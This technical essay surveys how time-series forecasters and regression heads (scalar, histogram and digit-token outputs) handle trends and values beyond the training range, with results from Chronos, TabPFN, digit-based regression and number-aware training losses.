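Chronos-Bolt has no bins, but it still underestimated every trend, especially the exponential one. Underestimating trends can be an advantage, because many apparent trends in real data don't last. On 36 real series, Bolt's average error was 1.19 on a scale similar to the one used by Roger and colleagues, compared with 1.26 for a small version of the original Chronos and 1.66 for exponential smoothing. Bolt's lead over exponential smoothing was large on series with weak trends (0.98 against 1.67), but too small to be statistically reliable on series with strong trends (1.39 against 1.64).

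Chronos-2 has the same weakness, at least with exponential growth. In *Foundations without Fundamentals*, Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave it 208 values of very simple series and had it forecast the next 48. Compared with always predicting the context's average, its error was about 1% as large on linear trends and 24% as large on exponential trends. On the exponential trends, the true series changed 1.9 times as much from step to step as the forecast did. Moirai and a third model, Toto, also fell short on exponential growth.

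When Ghoroghchian and colleagues trained Chronos-2 further on exponential series, its average percentage error and two measures of how far it underestimated movement all improved by more than half. Standardising and compressing the values therefore doesn't prevent a model from learning exponential growth. The result also supports the explanation that the original Chronos struggled with such trends because they were too rare in its training data. But training on all 28 kinds of series in the test suite reduced the percentage error by only about 5%. The researchers suspect that the model lacks the capacity to learn all the patterns at once, but say longer training might help.

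Forecasting models can also miss a trend by copying earlier values. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, find that these models often repeat an earlier part of the context and otherwise tend to drift towards the average. On physical systems such as turbulence and electrical recordings of the heart, a program that only copied from the context beat the leading models. Copying works well there because those systems keep returning to similar states. But in a series with a lasting trend, the future values lie outside the range of the context, so an exact copy can't reach them.

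The training task can favour forecasts inside the context's range. TabPFN-TS is a forecaster built on a model for tables. In training, that model receives a random selection of rows from an artificial table and predicts a value for each of the others. Since both groups come from the same table, the values to predict usually lie within the range of the given ones. *From Tables to Time* (2025) reports that the forecasts of TabPFN-TS stay within or close to that range, and attributes this to the random split. The limits here are the highest and lowest values in each context, rather than those in the training data. Rescaling can't remove them, because it changes the context and the future by the same factor, so future values outside the context's range stay outside it.

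## Predicting a quantity as digits, as a histogram or as one scalar

Chronos differs from most newer forecasters in its inputs, its outputs and its loss, so comparing them can't show what the bins alone contribute. *Decoding-based Regression* (Song and Bahri, 2025) kept the input side fixed and changed only the output. An encoder network turned a list of measurements into a vector, and one of several output layers, called heads, used the vector to predict the target, a single number.

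### Three heads and one number

The scalar head, like xVal's number head, outputs one value and trains on squared error. The histogram head divides the range of the training targets into equal bins and gives each bin a probability, as Chronos does. The digit head is a very small transformer that generates the number one token at a time, with each token depending on the ones before it. The histogram and digit heads both train on cross-entropy.

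A histogram head is in effect a digit head that outputs only one token. It makes one choice among a thousand bins instead of three choices among ten digits, much as one chunk token replaces several digit tokens.

Suppose the training targets run from 0 to 0.05 and the correct answer is 0.0437. In the normalised scheme, the digit head outputs the answer as a fraction of that range. Since 0.0437 / 0.05 = 0.874, the tokens are 8, 7, 4, 0. The 8 narrows the answer to between 0.040 and 0.045, the 7 to between 0.0435 and 0.0440, and so on.

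The unnormalised scheme doesn't need a range. It writes 0.0437 as 4.370 × 10⁻², with a token for the number's sign, the exponent's sign, the exponent and each of the four digits: +, −, 2, 4, 3, 7, 0.

| Head | Output for 0.0437 | Largest possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 0.874, then multiplied by 0.05 | no limit set by the head |
| Histogram with 256 bins | bin 224 | 0.0499 |
| Normalised digits | 8, 7, 4, 0 | 0.049995 |
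| Unnormalised digits | +, −, 2, 4, 3, 7, 0 | 9,999,000,000 |

If the correct answer to a new question is 0.08, the histogram and the normalised digits can't express it. The unnormalised head can output +, −, 2, 8, 0, 0, 0, but is unlikely to do so because no training answer had an 8 after the exponent −2. Fujisawa and Kanai's transformer similarly avoided sums above 3000.

Some histogram heads have open ends. The one in *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) covers three standard deviations on either side of the mean training target and adds half a bell curve at each end. It predicts the mean of the whole distribution, so even with all the probability in one tail, its prediction can't be more than about 3.4 standard deviations from the mean training target.

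### How many digits the data can support

As with narrower bins in Chronos, more digits leave fewer training examples for each possible value. Song and Bahri prove a formula for this trade-off, for a head flexible enough to fit any distribution over its outputs. If the head writes k binary digits and has N training examples from a distribution with density f, its expected squared error in estimating f is approximately

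error ≈ (4⁻ᵏ / 12) · ∫ f′(y)² dy + 2ᵏ / N

The first term comes from treating the density as flat inside each bin, which matters most where f is steep. The second comes from having few examples per bin. With 16,384 examples from a bell curve centred on 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.25 and cut off at 0 and 1, the formula gives 0.0041 for four binary digits, 0.0027 for five and 0.0041 for six. About five digits also worked best in the experiment.

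The formula also applies to a histogram with 2ᵏ bins. With only 1,024 examples and more than nine digits, the histogram head followed the formula closely, but the digit head did better than the formula predicts. Song and Bahri suggest that the digit head tends to learn smooth distributions instead of fitting the noise in nearly empty bins.

### Results inside the training range

The heads performed nearly equally well on artificial functions with about 100,000 training examples. Song and Bahri scored how well the predictions put the answers in the right order, with 100 being perfect. The scores ranged from 88.9 to 89.6 with five input variables, where the digit heads were slightly ahead, and from 86.0 to 86.8 with 20 variables, where they were slightly behind.

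The heads differed more clearly on functions with very steep sections or a huge range of values. The scalar head needs its targets rescaled to a small interval, so if a curve rises to a million, the differences between ordinary values almost vanish. The unnormalised digit head followed such curves well.

On real datasets with up to 10,000 training examples, the unnormalised digit head beat the scalar head in most tasks, and both digit heads beat the histogram head in the vast majority. When Song and Bahri varied the amount of data from about ten examples to about 10,000, the histogram head stopped improving early in some tasks and never caught up with the digit heads. With very little data, the scalar head's errors were so extreme that Song and Bahri had to restrict its output to the training range, so it could no longer predict values outside that range.

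Their comparison of predicted probabilities is less convincing because the scores don't seem comparable. They report the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a head gives more probability to the correct answer, and the histogram head scored worse than both digit heads on all 25 datasets. On one of them, TamiElectric, a mixture of bell curves scored 0.01, the normalised digit head 0.69 and the histogram head 2.70. Heads that had learned nothing and spread their probability evenly would score almost the same: 0 for a density over a range of width 1, ln 2 = 0.69 for each binary digit, and ln 16 = 2.77 for 16 bins. The digit scores therefore appear to be averages per token instead of totals for the whole number, which would give the digit heads an unfair advantage.

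Digits also did better in two studies with text inputs. *Regression Language Models for Code* (2025) compares how well different heads predict the accuracy of neural-network designs after training on several datasets with very different ranges. The rank correlation with the true values was 0.48 for a scalar head, 0.72 for a scalar head with each dataset rescaled, and 0.80 for a digit head without rescaling. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (2025) attributes part of the advantage of digits to cross-entropy, which keeps tasks with large numbers from dominating training. It also reports that a thousand number tokens, from 0 to 999, worked far worse than ten digits.

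### A test above the training targets

Song and Bahri did not test answers outside the range of the training targets. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) did in *TabularMath*, but they compared complete models that differ in much more than their heads. They turned 100 school mathematics problems into programs and used each program to fill a table with inputs and answers. They took 128 rows from each table, trained on the 102 with the lowest answers and tested on the 26 with the highest. About 96% of the test answers were larger than every training answer, while most of the inputs stayed within their training ranges. For comparison, they also split the rows at random.

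An answer counted as correct if it was right after rounding to a whole number. A negative R² means a model did worse than always giving the average of the test answers.

| Model | Correct, random split | Correct, highest answers | Median R², highest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 5.2% | 0.0% | −4.06 |
| TabM (neural network) | 9.8% | 0.3% | −1.18 |
| TabPFN v2 | 25.3% | 3.8% | −1.34 |
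| TabPFN v2.5 | 39.5% | 7.8% | 0.76 |
| gpt-oss-120b, writing numbers as text | 49.6% | 39.2% | −1.25 |
| Search for a formula | 81.9% | 76.1% | 1.00 |
| Always the highest training answer | 1.0% | 3.9% | −1.67 |

TabPFN v2 has a histogram head with predefined bins, according to *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026). The model's R² was only slightly better than that of always predicting the highest training value. This is consistent with the limit that *From Tables to Time* reports for forecasts made with the same model. TabPFN v2's successor had an R² of 0.76, which means it predicted values above the training maximum and roughly followed the trend, but it rarely got the exact answer.

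The language model was exactly right much more often, yet its R² was negative, so some of its answers must have been far off. Part of the error comes from the scoring, because Cheng and colleagues counted a reply of "unknown" as zero. The model also had advantages unrelated to its output tokens. It could read the column names, which may hint at the calculation, and it had learned mathematics from text. The formula search did best because it looked for a rule, and a correct rule works for numbers of any size.

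### One wrong exponent token

The table shows a drawback of an open range, using the example of how 0.0437 changes in the unnormalised scheme when one of its seven tokens is wrong.

| Wrong token | Answer |
|---|---|
| Last digit, 1 instead of 0 | 0.04371 |
| First digit, 5 instead of 4 | 0.0537 |
| Exponent, 1 instead of 2 | 0.437 |
| Sign of the exponent, + instead of − | 437 |

Cross-entropy doesn't account for how much a wrong digit changes the number. With three exponent digits, getting one wrong can change the answer by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰ or more. In the normalised scheme, no answer can be wrong by more than the width of the training range.

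Chen and colleagues measured the damage on 100 real datasets. For each test case, they drew 128 samples from a digit head and took either their median or their mean. The table shows R², averaged over the datasets.

| Scheme | Median of samples | Mean of samples | Mean, outliers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised digits | 0.612 | 0.637 | not needed |
| Sign, digits, one exponent token | −2.5 × 10⁹ | −6.8 × 10²⁴ | 0.610 |
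| Sign, exponent digits, other digits | −3.0 × 10¹⁷ | −2.8 × 10¹⁷ | 0.620 |

A few absurd answers can produce such averages. Most of the unnormalised heads' predictions were reasonable, since these heads ranked the answers almost as well as the normalised one, with rank correlations of about 0.76 and 0.77 when the researchers used the median.

### Combining several samples

The simplest remedy is to draw several samples and take the median. If five samples are 0.043, 0.044, 0.044, 0.045 and 0.44, the mean is 0.123 but the median is 0.044. In *OmniPred*, Song, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this on a 200-million-parameter model that predicts experimental results from text descriptions. On records of automated machine learning, they drew 64 samples per prediction and measured the error as a share of each experiment's range, with a maximum of 1. The average error was 0.15 with the median, 0.22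 with the most likely sample and 0.23 with the mean. On artificial functions that the model had learned almost perfectly, the three methods did equally well.

The median fails if more than half the samples are far off in the same direction, as must have happened in some of Chen and colleagues' tests. The median also isn't the best choice for squared error when there are no outliers, which is why the mean did better with normalised digits.

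Song and Bahri borrowed another remedy from error-correcting codes. They trained the head to write the number several times and took a majority vote at each token position. If the exponents in three copies are 2, 2 and 1, the vote gives 2. Without repetition, averaging more samples increased the error, because each sample was another chance to draw an outlier. Repetition reduced the error substantially, although too many copies made the task harder to learn.

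A model can also predict a number without sampling. *RELISH* (2026) describes RAFT, which takes a fixed list of candidate answers, such as 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100, and averages them, weighted by the probability the model gives each. The prediction therefore can't exceed the largest candidate.

### Penalising distance between digits

Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues (2024), in *Regress, Don’t Guess*, changed the training instead. Their number token loss adds a penalty for numerical distance to the usual cross-entropy. If the model gives probability pⱼ to the token with value vⱼ, and the correct token has value y, the two versions are

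squared version = (y − Σ pⱼvⱼ)²

distance version = Σ pⱼ · |y − vⱼ|

The squared version compares the correct value with the average prediction, so it can miss large errors. If the correct digit is 4 and the model assigns half its probability to 0 and half to 8, the average is 4 and the penalty is zero. The distance version gives a penalty of 4 in this case, and its penalty is zero only when all the probability is on the correct digit. It adds about 1% to the time needed to compute the loss.

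The researchers tested the distance version on T5 models with digit tokens. A 220-million-parameter model trained on 26 million mathematics problems solved 75% of new problems of the same kinds, compared with 64% with cross-entropy alone. On a harder set it solved 43%, compared with 37%, but that set mixes larger numbers with longer calculations, so it doesn't isolate extrapolation to larger values. When rating how funny jokes are, the typical error fell from 2.01 to 1.81, about the same as the 1.82 of a scalar head.

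A multiplication test came closer to length extrapolation. Models trained on factors of up to five digits were tested on problems with at least one six-digit factor. The new loss cut the percentage error of one IBM Granite model by about two thirds, but did not change GPT-2 Medium's. *HouseholdBench* (2026) reports that adding this loss during fine-tuning improved predictions of households' economic behaviour.

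The loss still weights every digit place equally. If the correct number is 500, putting all the probability on the digits 4, 9 and 9 gives a loss of 1 + 9 + 9 = 19, while putting it on 9, 0 and 0 gives a loss of only 4, although 499 is much closer to 500 than 900 is. An exponent that is off by one adds no more to the loss than a last digit that is off by one. Zuo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment*, describe a later loss, NTIL, that weights digits by place and also penalises the error of the whole number. They note that it takes several times as long to compute as cross-entropy.

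### Rewarding the whole number

Chen and colleagues train on the whole number by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with high rewards more likely. Their method, GenRe², starts from a digit head trained with cross-entropy. The head writes several complete answers to each training question, and a program converts each one into a number. The reward is

reward = −(predicted value − correct value)²

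with both values on a standardised scale. In the more successful version, the program also scores the answer that the head gives when it always picks the most likely token. Training then raises the probability of samples that beat this answer and lowers the probability of those that do worse. If the correct value is 0.0437, an answer of 0.437 has a penalty about 1.7 million times as large as an answer of 0.0440, so this reward does reflect the importance of the exponent.

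The main test used the same 100 datasets, with eight binary digits in the normalised scheme. The digit head therefore had 256 possible values, one for each central bin in the histogram head. The digit results use the mean of 128 samples.

| Head and training | Root-mean-square error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 0.556 | 0.571 |
| Histogram | 0.544 | 0.617 |
| Digits, cross-entropy | 0.533 | 0.637 |
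| Digits, with number token loss | 0.531 | 0.639 |
| Digits, with reinforcement learning | 0.515 | 0.651 |

Reinforcement learning helped more than the number token loss, but how the samples were combined mattered about as much. Taking the median of the samples instead of the mean gave the digit head trained on cross-entropy an error of 0.548, slightly worse than the histogram head's.

The method did not fully solve the problem of outliers. In the scheme with one exponent token, it raised the R² of the median from −2.5 × 10⁹ to 0.606, but the R² of the mean stayed hugely negative. In the scheme with several exponent digits, both stayed hugely negative.

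In another test, a pretrained model predicted how long programs take to run on a graphics chip. Further training with cross-entropy lowered its R² from about 0 to −225, and adding the distance version of the number token loss lowered it to −482. Reinforcement learning improved the ordering of the predictions but left R² at about 0, the same score as always predicting the average.

### Two likely answers

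When two answers are equally likely, a scalar head trained on squared error minimizes its expected loss by predicting their average, much as TimesFM did when a series switched at random between 0 and 1. A histogram head can instead give probability to each answer, as Chronos did, and so can a digit head. If 0.12 and 0.87 are equally likely, a digit head can split the probability for the first digit evenly between 1 and 8, then predict 2 after the 1 and 7 after the 8. Because its second digit depends on the first, it doesn't mix the two answers into 0.17 or 0.82, as a head that predicts all digits at once could.

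Song and colleagues showed that their model could represent two answers for the same input by training it on functions whose values randomly switched sign. Its samples formed two curves, one the mirror image of the other. A mixture of bell curves can also represent two answers, but someone has to choose the number of bell curves in advance.

Averaging the samples loses this benefit, and reinforcement learning with a squared-error reward can remove it during training. If 0.12 and 0.87 are equally likely to be correct, always answering either one has an average penalty of 0.28, while always answering 0.495, halfway between them, has a penalty of 0.14, so the midpoint gets the higher reward. Chen and colleagues did not test a case with two likely answers, but they found that their method made the samples much less varied. A single sample was more accurate than one from the original model, but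 the best of many samples per question was less accurate.
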